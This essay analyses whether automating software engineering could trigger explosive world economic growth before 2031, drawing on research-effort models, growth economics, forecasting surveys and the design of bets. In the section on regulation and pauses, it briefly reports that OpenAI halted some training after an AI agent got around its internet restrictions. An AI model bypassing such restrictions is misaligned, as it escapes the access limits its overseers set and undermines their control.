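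Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an AI system that could do an expert researcher's work needed no more computing power than those models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

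A workforce this large would speed up research at first. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. After full automation, the AI workforce grows in step with algorithmic efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above one, because each doubling of total effort more than doubles the AI workforce, and slows if *r* is below one.

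Using an average *r* of about 1.4, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. They start from the recent pace of one doubling every four and a half months, so progress would become ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of *r* with Tadepalli's own. The published estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (whose work Chan and colleagues used), Erdil and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The last column of the table shows the results of Chan and colleagues' calculation using each central value of *r* and keeping their other assumptions.

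| Estimate | Type of AI | Central *r* | Range | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 9 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.6 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |

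If a company fully automated AI research at the start of 2029, progress would become ten times as fast before 2031 only if *r* were at least about 1.26. The calculation leaves out the initial jump from the new workforce, which would shorten all these times, and shortages of computing and data, which would lengthen them.

The highest estimate is for language models, the most relevant kind of AI, but it may be too high. Companies were using far more computing power each year during the period it covers, and some new methods work well only at large scale. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may therefore have depended on the extra computing power. However, most estimates of *r* could be too low because they leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training.

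Each trip around the research loop also takes time, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the "generation time". He shows that the curves in such models can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. A growth explosion doesn't require infinite AI, but the generation time still matters because the claim has a deadline. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and at three months per generation, only eight generations would fit into 2029 and 2030. Companies could fit in more by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one each time.

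### Computing power for experiments

Twenty million AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took up the other 10%.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in relative prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their main model, the two are good substitutes, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same computers. In another version, which accounts for experiments growing with the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra computing.

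The results differ so much because they depend on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company has ten times as much computing power for research as it did a few years ago. If experiments have stayed the same size, it can run ten times as many. But if each experiment has to be a tenth the size of the largest training run, and those runs have also grown tenfold, it can run only as many as before.

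Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more and more of them. This works if experiments can stay small. But a company that learns to train today's best model with half the computing will probably use the freed computing to train a better one. A test at a tenth of the new model's scale would still use a tenth as much computing as the full training run. Chan and colleagues accept that more efficient algorithms would not remove the limit in this case.

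They also point out that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. It is an open question whether AI could do so for the discoveries that matter most. Whitfill and Wu, who also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, had little data on research computing or wages. Their two results cover almost the whole range from no limit to a complete one, so they are weak evidence for either side.

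A company could resolve much of the uncertainty about this gain by randomly varying how much labour and computing each team gets and comparing what the teams achieve. It would be cheaper, though less reliable, to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

If computing power turns out to be the limit, AI will still improve, because companies would keep adding chips and running larger experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But progress would depend on how fast companies could build and power data centres, and automating software engineering would do little to speed that up.

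### Research judgement

A researcher has to choose a question, find an experiment that could answer it and decide whether to believe the result. An AI could do more than 99% of software engineering and still be poor at all three.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the difference directly. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

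Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have favoured answers that resembled their own. But this is the closest test so far of whether automated engineering leads to automated research, and it did not lead to it in either case.

Other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But that comparison covers single decisions, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to make a long series of them without anyone correcting them.

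If AI research were already accelerating sharply, agents should be handling much longer research tasks every few months. Ramez Naam found that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks grew slowly, which is evidence against a sharp acceleration, although his finding covers only four months.

Many models of an intelligence explosion leave out differences in judgement by assuming that enough ordinary researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can't do a task that is beyond its abilities, however many copies a company runs. Research then accelerates only if the share that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough and the cost of running AI on the rest keeps falling fast enough.

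In this model, progress can accelerate even if the human share of research work never reaches zero, so the 99% threshold has no special importance. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining research work. At that rate, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about two and a half doublings, or 11 months at the pace METR measured from 2023 to 2025.

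He concludes that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough for an acceleration, but that its running costs are falling only just fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion less likely. The model also assumes that METR's tasks are typical of AI research, although they require little of the judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

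### From AI research to other work

Even a rapid acceleration in AI research might not speed up the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do other paid work. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so AI can practise on such problems millions of times. It has no comparable way to practise negotiating a contract or managing a hospital ward.

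Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them fast enough. Suppose the sum in the condition for acceleration, *d* + *u* × *c*, is 1.3, so that AI research is accelerating. If each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further rises 0.4% less effective at improving broad capabilities, the sum for those capabilities is 0.9. AI would keep getting better at other jobs, but that progress would not accelerate.

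The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where no examples exist, and simulations wouldn't help much because AI researchers couldn't judge success at a job they didn't yet understand.

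This objection is weaker for jobs that leave a good written record, such as much of accounting or law. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very little experience. People could then let such a model learn an unfamiliar job by doing it, as a new employee does, but it would gain much of its experience only as fast as the job provided it.

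In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are more optimistic about how far the gains would spread. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, they expect total research effort to grow so fast that the world makes a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

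A century of progress in a decade would be close to a growth explosion. At the postwar US average of 1.2% a year, productivity would multiply by 3.3 in a hundred years. The same rise in ten years would take productivity growth of 12.7% a year, slightly more than the 12% needed for the economy to grow 15% a year. But productivity would rise that fast only if new technology also spread through the economy ten times as fast as it used to, and faster research alone would not ensure that.

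Current data give a lower estimate. If AI now adds 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth, the middle of the OECD's range, and this contribution rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress, then progress ten times as fast would add 4 points and raise world growth to about 7%. World growth of 15% would need AI progress about 30 times as fast as today's.

That calculation could be far off in either direction. In a weak-link economy, AI might add little until it can do the tasks that hold everything else back, and then add a great deal. If AI's progress were mostly in narrow capabilities, even a thirtyfold acceleration could leave growth well below 15%. The effects measured so far are small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average,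 the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

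## Estimating how soon the gains could appear in world GDP

If AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, world output will still take time to jump, because companies will have to learn to use the AI, build the computers it runs on and get whatever it can't supply. The growth claim is true only if they do this early enough to affect the figures for 2030.

### Why growth could explode once machines replace labour

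Investment alone can't keep growth high, because a country can't build more workers as it builds machines, and extra machines add less and less when there are too few people to run them. Davidson's 2021 report considers what would change if AI could do the workers' jobs too. Companies could then buy labour as they buy machines, and the extra output would pay for more AI workers, which would increase output again.

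In the simplest version of this argument, output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*, which includes the AI. If people invest a fraction *i* of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth = *i* × *Y*/*K* − δ.

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the economy starts with $2.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. With those numbers, growth is 3%. To grow 15%, the world would have to invest half its output, or each dollar of capital would have to yield a dollar of output a year. A computer that does an accountant's work might pay for itself that quickly. Houses, roads and power stations take much longer, and they are a large part of the world's capital.

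Replacing labour therefore removes a limit on growth but does not immediately make growth explosive. Growth rises further if AI also does research, because better technology raises the output from each dollar of capital. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu, who reviewed these arguments, gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. That date is seventy years after the growth claim's deadline.

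### Benjamin Jones's doubts and Davidson's replies

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, reviewed Davidson's report and thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.)

Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on how slow growth was in the distant past. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year plausible. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive to the starting rate, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. Neither argument helps much in judging whether growth could accelerate this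 way by 2030, because the earlier acceleration took generations.

Jones worries more about weak links. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming makes up only a couple of percent of US GDP because its products have become so cheap. He adds that even if machines could do all the work in an industry, more machines might not improve what it sells. Self-driving cars would save the cost of drivers, but passengers wouldn't arrive any sooner, and with enough extra cars on the road they would arrive later. In such an industry, doubling the capital doesn't double the output, so the simple formula for growth doesn't hold.

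Davidson replied that AI could raise output a great deal before anyone had to rebuild physical infrastructure. If AI learned as well as the best people, it could supply as much medical advice, law, teaching and therapy as anyone wanted. It could also guide plumbers and factory workers through their jobs in real time. He noted that world average income was about $10,000 a year while some people consumed more than $1 million, so raising everyone to that level within 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. He thought this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, but that seems unlikely because rich people's spending includes houses and aircraft. Jones answered that many countries don't use the technology that already exists, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that he saw no explanation of how AI would solve those problems.

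Jones and Davidson also disagreed about the size of the gain. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold rise. Davidson used an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, while Jones's result corresponds to one of about 0.37. But even Jones's 50% gain, if spread over four years and added to normal growth of 3%, would make the economy grow by about 14% a year.

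Jones and Davidson came closest to agreeing about speed. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than endless growth at that rate. Davidson accepted that doctors, lawyers and other threatened workers could delay automation significantly, but he expected that any region that allowed automation would grow faster than the rest, so that others would follow or shrink in importance. This regional competition is a reason to expect explosive growth eventually, but it gives little support to a forecast for 2030.

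### How quickly the simulations accelerate

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, weak links disappear gradually. Research makes machines more productive, companies automate a task once machines can do it for less money than people, and the extra output funds more research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and the simulations run at two speeds.

In the slower version, machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. This version starts with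 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the US economy's actual growth rate, so its dates are probably too early.

The wait is long because growth builds on itself slowly when it starts low. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above one. It is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. In a simplified form of their model, an economy that starts at a growth rate of *g* will after *t* years be growing at

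*g* / (1 − (Φ − 1) × *g* × *t*).

If the feedback strength Φ is 2.06, growth takes about 25 years to rise from 3% to 15%. To get there in four years, Φ would have to be about 7.7. Feedback close to the strength that Jones and Tonetti estimate therefore can't produce an explosion before 2031. For growth to explode that soon, AI would have to take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

People who find these models too cautious, such as Bayesian Investor, expect that. In the model's slower version, machines at first take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the faster version about 4%. If the shares of income going to workers and owners of capital stay stable, output per person grows by roughly 0.5% plus 1.43 times the automation rate. Growth of 15% would therefore require machines to take over about 10% of the remaining tasks every year. If AI took over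 half of them within four years, the automation rate would be 17% and output per person would grow by about 25% a year.

So a weak-link model can produce explosive growth if automation is fast enough. It is hard to say exactly how much faster than in the past it would have to be, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines were doing in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". But the rule also requires the capital stock to keep pace. Suppose that AI supplied half of all paid work in unlimited amounts, and that every displaced worker found an equally productive job in the other half, while the world's stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. With the elasticity at 0.3, output would rise by about 48%, or 10% a year over four years. Fast automation would therefore probably fall short of the threshold unless the stock of machines and buildings also grew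 quickly.

### Anthropic's extreme scenario

The most detailed published route to 15% growth by 2030 is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the AI company Anthropic. It models the US economy up to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. Charles Jones is a co-author, so the paper is not independent of his work with Tonetti, although it uses a higher elasticity (0.5).

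The model multiplies the share of work AI can do by the share of that work for which people use it, and then by the productivity gain from each use.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all US work that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
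| GDP compared with a US economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4% is about 16.6% in ordinary year-on-year terms. That would be enough for the fast-growth side to win Moll's bet.

In the technical paper's extreme scenario, AI can do about 80% of knowledge work but people use it for only 60% of that, so it does almost half. Some accounts make this sound like the automation of all office work. Financial Express reports that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes AI that beats people at the vast majority of them. The scenario still covers managers, teachers, lawyers, salespeople and office staff as well as engineers, so it does not support the idea that automating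 software engineering would be enough to cause explosive growth.

More than half of the extra output comes from extra capital. In the extreme scenario, the US capital stock at the start of 2030 is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Based on the paper's figures for output and the return on capital, the difference is about $66 trillion of computers, buildings and equipment, or roughly two years of US GDP. Americans would have to install nearly all of it within three and a half years, whereas the country normally invests about $6 trillion a year at the investment rate in Jones and Tonetti's model.

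Korinek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that much of the new capital would be computers, which companies can finance from all over the world and install within a year or two. When they assumed that capital responds less to its rate of return, the gain in GDP fell from 32% to 21%. If the gain built up along a similar path, growth in the final year would be about 11%. The extreme scenario thus depends heavily on how fast companies can build, which nobody has measured under such conditions.

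Other simplifications could make the estimate too low. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also assumes that AI's gains raise research spending but that new discoveries don't speed up automation, so faster research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030. Any effect of AI on its own progress has to be built into the assumptions about what AI can do. According to Anthropic, some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

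Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the resulting $44 trillion US economy at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. According to Financial Express, he conceded that it sounded far-fetched and said that new industries and inventions would have to emerge.

World growth would be lower still, and a boom in the United States alone would raise it only to about 5%. The boost would probably be smaller in poorer countries, which have more farmers and builders and fewer office workers. If all rich countries, with about 40% of world output, followed Anthropic's most extreme scenario at the same time, and poorer countries got half the boost on top of normal growth of 4%, GWP would grow by about 13%, so even a worldwide version of the scenario could miss a 15% threshold.

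### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast US growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The project came largely from the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants took eight hours on average and had to explain their answers.

The rapid scenario assumes far more than the automation claim requires. In it, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It must do all this as cheaply and reliably as people.

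| Group | People in the final sample | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the expert forecasts as growth of around 4% under rapid progress, but that figure is for 2050. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and superforecasters gave it slightly less.

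The forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence about explosive growth in 2030. They leave out 2030, and AI might reach the rapid scenario's level only at the end of that year. They are also five-year averages, which hide a late acceleration. If the US economy grew by 2.5% a year from 2025 through 2028 and then by 15% in 2029, the average would be 4.9%, within the range economists thought plausible under rapid progress.

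The forecasts for the late 2040s are better evidence about the causal claim, because by then the world would have had well over a decade to adopt the AI. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, so most of these economists evidently doubt that AI which outperforms people at most tasks would ever cause explosive growth. The AI experts were less skeptical. When Karger and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts under rapid progress, the probability of average growth of 10% or more was at least a tenth, even for the period to 2029.

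Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, so it may not represent either profession well. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference, but that wouldn't correct the results if people with unusual views were keener to take part. Among those who responded, long-run forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Grilo's doubt that automated engineering would lead to a growth explosion is also about AI's economic effects.

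### Adoption

Economists in the survey most often said powerful AI would add so little to growth because it would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Korinek told Michigan Public that even amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

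In late 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, according to census data that Korinek and colleagues cite. Many of those firms used it for only a few tasks. The paper's starting point for mid-2026 is that AI can do 14% of all work and that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to grow 21-fold to reach the extreme scenario's 30% by January 2030, which means doubling every nine and a half months.

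AI could spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors, while offices can use AI over their existing internet connections. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work of fitting itself into a company's systems. But managers would still have to decide what to trust it with, and customers, insurers and courts would have to accept the results. Small trials wouldn't shorten the delay much if the worst mistakes took a year to be discovered.

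### Robots, buildings and power

Knowledge work is only part of the economy, and doing more of it soon runs into physical limits. If AI designs houses ten times as fast, building them still requires land, cement and crews.

Robots could remove some of those limits, but probably not before 2031. Factories worldwide have recently installed about half a million industrial robots a year. If companies installed a million versatile robots in 2027 and doubled annual installations each year after that, they would have installed 15 million by the end of 2030, more than half of them in the final year. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, they would do the work of 45 million people, a little over 1% of the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion.

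Computers are a less severe limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. At that rate, doing 30% of the world's work would take about 54 times as many computers as OpenAI has. The total stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, fast enough to multiply by 54 in a little over three years, and OpenAI owns only part of that stock, so less growth would be needed. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but a shortage of chips doesn't rule out explosive growth.

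Electricity supply is harder to expand that quickly, because power stations and transmission lines often take years to approve and build. More efficient chips and models would reduce the electricity needed. The economists in the survey listed energy, chips and data-centre construction among their reasons for expecting modest growth, but they were not required to estimate how much delay each would cause.

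### Regulation and pauses

Many countries let only licensed people prescribe drugs, represent clients in court or approve a building's design. Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gave legal approval. Benjamin Jones replied that this person would then limit output. If doctors spend five minutes checking each case instead of twenty minutes handling it, they can treat at most four times as many patients, however many AI systems the hospital runs.

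Fast automation would also make new restrictions more likely. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, 17.9% of knowledge workers are unemployed by 2030 and their pay is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. Overall US unemployment reaches 11.9%, compared with an annual peak of slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. The model includes no government response. In practice, governments might tax AI, limit lay-offs or slow their own use of AI, and any of these could reduce growth in the year that matters most for the bet.

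AI companies have also slowed themselves down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August 2026, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

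Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast for 2030, and competitors may carry on while one company stops. But a six-month pause across all the leading companies would delay every later step by up to six months, although businesses could use the time to adopt the AI they already had.

### Working back from December 2030

The last year that counts for the growth claim is 2030, and to qualify, its average world output has to be at least 15% above the 2029 average. If world growth stays at 3% until the start of 2030, output then has to grow by about 28% a year. If growth speeds up at the start of July 2029, a steady rate of about 17% a year is enough.

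Before growth can accelerate, AI has to progress from doing more than 99% of software engineering to doing most other knowledge work. Companies must then adopt the AI and build what it needs. The table subtracts the time these steps take from the date when growth has to accelerate.

| | Everything goes right | Fast | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth starts to accelerate | January 2030 | July 2029 | July 2029 |
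| Time for adoption and construction | 1 year | 18 months | 3 years |
| AI can do most knowledge work by | January 2029 | January 2028 | July 2026 |
| Wait between automated engineering and that point | 6 months | 1 year | 21 months |
| **Latest date for automating software engineering** | **July 2028** | **January 2027** | **October 2024** |
| The same, if half of adoption and construction happens during the wait | January 2029 | October 2027 | April 2026 |

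The two waits, 1 year and 21 months, are Greenblatt's estimates of how long AI would take to go from automating research to beating people at every job, or at remote work. AI may well automate engineering before research, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did. In that case, the wait from automated engineering would be longer and the latest dates would be earlier.

The slower column allows three years for adoption and construction, slightly less than Anthropic's extreme scenario does. The shorter periods are guesses about what might be possible with AI's help, and no technology of comparable importance has spread through the world economy in a year or 18 months.

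The last row matters because companies are already building data centres and reorganising work around today's models, so part of the delay will be over by the time better ones arrive. Even with this overlap, and with every other step going unusually well, AI would have to automate software engineering by about the start of 2029. The deadline is autumn 2027 in the fast column and has already passed in the slower one.

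Even if software engineering were automated later than these dates, explosive growth could still come before 2031, but something else would have to have prepared the economy for it. For example, AI might already be doing most other knowledge work when it mastered the last one percent of engineering. That last step would then contribute little to growth.

The timing of automation also affects how much a failed forecast would prove. If AI passes the 99% mark in software engineering only in mid-2029, nearly everyone should expect 3% growth in 2030, including those who think an explosion will follow a few years later.

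## Writing the question, setting the odds and reading early signs

If you ask people whether automating software engineering will cause explosive growth before 2031, two of them may both answer 1% and still disagree about nearly everything. One doubts that AI will get past 99% of the work. The other expects it to, and thinks little will follow. Three questions separate these beliefs:

1. Will AI do more than 99% of software engineering before 2029?
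2. Will gross world product (GWP) grow by at least 15% in any calendar year before 2031?
3. If AI does more than 99% of software engineering before 2029, will GWP grow by at least 15% in any calendar year before 2031?

The third question is conditional and counts only if its condition comes true. The condition needs an earlier deadline than the outcome. Otherwise the sceptic would win if AI passed the mark in the last months of 2030, because the economy would have no time to respond. The end of 2028 is about the latest deadline that leaves enough time. A 2027 deadline would leave more, but the condition would probably not be met by then.

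If the condition fails, the third question is void and both sides get their stakes back, even if AI passes 99% in February 2029. Explosive growth without automation also voids the third question, although it settles the second. Forecasters may want to ask the first question again with a deadline of the end of 2030, the date Greenblatt and Grilo were discussing, but only the 2028 version matches the third question.

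### Finding the number that carries the dispute

The answers combine as follows:

P(explosion) = P(automation) × P(explosion if automation) + P(no automation) × P(explosion if no automation).

Here "automation" means passing 99% before 2029. Take two invented forecasters, A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Automation before 2029 | 60% | 20% |
| Explosion if automation | 40% | 2% |
| Explosion if no automation | 1% | 0.2% |
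| **Explosion overall** | **24.4%** | **0.6%** |
| Overall, if A and B swap only their automation figures | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| Overall, if they swap only their figures for an explosion after automation | 1.6% | 8.2% |

If A and B swap their automation figures, A still thinks an explosion about seven times as likely as B does. If they swap their conditional figures instead, B thinks an explosion more likely than A does. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what automation would do, so arguing about benchmarks would waste their time. Another pair could easily disagree mainly about how likely automation is. Grilo said that he and Greenblatt differed on the 99% threshold, but neither has given the three numbers that would show how much this difference matters.

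The formula also shows when forecasts don't fit together well. Suppose Greenblatt, whose dates imply roughly a 25% chance of an explosion, gave software engineering a 30% chance of passing 99% before 2029, close to his 2026 figure for full automation of AI research by then. If he put the chance of an explosion without that automation at 1%, he would have to put the chance with it at about 80%. Most people who noticed this would want to change one of the other numbers.

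A and B can both expect to gain from a bet on the third question at any implied probability between 2% and 40%. At 20%, A stakes $2,000 against B's $8,000. If the condition comes true, A expects to gain $2,000 and B expects to gain $1,800. But B thinks the bet has an 80% chance of being void, which cuts his expected gain today to $360. A bet on growth alone at 12.5%, with the same $10,000 in total, would give each an expected gain of about $1,200. B therefore has a financial reason to prefer the second question, on growth alone, even though they would both learn more from the third.

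### Why the third question can't show cause

Some prediction markets already run conditional questions. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a contract that costs $0.12. If the condition fails, the buyer gets the $0.12 back. If it comes true, the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome. Dynomight accepts that the price might match the conditional probability perfectly, but objects that it still wouldn't show what would happen if somebody made the condition true.

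That objection applies to A's 40%. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that AI good enough to automate software engineering by 2028 would also be good at most other work. He gives explosive growth a 70% chance if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 40%. His estimate for automating software engineering alone is closer to the 10%, so B could agree with him about that and still lose money to him.

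The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to guide government decisions, argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a coin toss decides whether a policy goes ahead, no other factor can affect both the policy and the outcome. But nobody can randomize whether the world automates software engineering. The best available substitute is to add a version of the third question that counts only if AI does more than 99% of software engineering but less than half of other computer-based work. This version would probably be void, but it comes much closer to testing the causal claim.

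### Greenblatt's cash offer

Greenblatt proposed in 2025 that Grilo pay him $50,000 immediately. Greenblatt would pay back $75,000 if AI could not do a typical senior engineer's job by 2031. He reached that sum by adding 20% to the stake and then 5.5 years of interest at 4.5%, which makes about $76,400 before rounding.

Grilo could have invested the $50,000 instead. If he can earn a return of *r* a year and thinks the milestone will fail with probability *q*, he breaks even when

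*q* × $75,000 = $50,000 × (1 + *r*)^5.5.

| Return Grilo could earn elsewhere | What $50,000 would become | Chance of failure he needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $63,700 | 85% |
| 7.6% | $74,800 | 99.7% |
| 10% | $84,500 | None is high enough |

Grilo replied that shares had returned 5% a year from 1900 to 2022 and might return about 10% over the next five years. At 10%, he would lose even if he were certain that the milestone would fail. The middle row may be the fairest, because his 5% is a return after inflation, while Greenblatt's $75,000 was a fixed sum. Adding 2.5% inflation gives about 7.6%. Even safe returns have risen since. The 30-year US government bond yielded 5.48% in mid-November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). At that rate, Grilo would need the milestone to have an 89% chance of failing.

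The bet also didn't test the dispute about growth. Grilo would have lost $50,000 if AI had passed the milestone in 2029, even if the world economy had kept growing at 3%, as he expected. If AI had narrowly failed, he would have won without learning anything about how automation affects an economy. He had already agreed that AI would largely automate the work, yet the odds required him to be at least 85% confident that it would fail to do something he half expected.

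The same cash-first design could test the claim of explosive growth. Suppose B pays A $1,000 now and gets a larger sum back after five years if there has been no explosion. At 4.5% interest, B needs at least $1,253 back, and A will promise up to $1,648. If B expects 10% from shares, he needs $1,620. They can then agree only on a sum between $1,620 and $1,648, even though A thinks an explosion is over 40 times as likely as B does. Over five years, a disagreement about investment returns can leave little room for a bet between people who disagree greatly about AI.

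Putting both stakes into the same share fund avoids this, because neither side gives up the return while waiting. Barnett's bets on growth are also in shares because, as Caplan points out, $2,000 will be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett is right.

### Default, and what the winnings would be worth

People who expect a catastrophe have good reason to want to be paid before it happens. Grilo had already made such a bet, which he describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he picks, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation, payable in January 2028.

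Grilo compared this with leaving the money in shares. At 5% a year after inflation, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years, so he needed to receive only 60% of the promised €20,000 on average to match that. He expected about 90%. Since he put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, nearly all his risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

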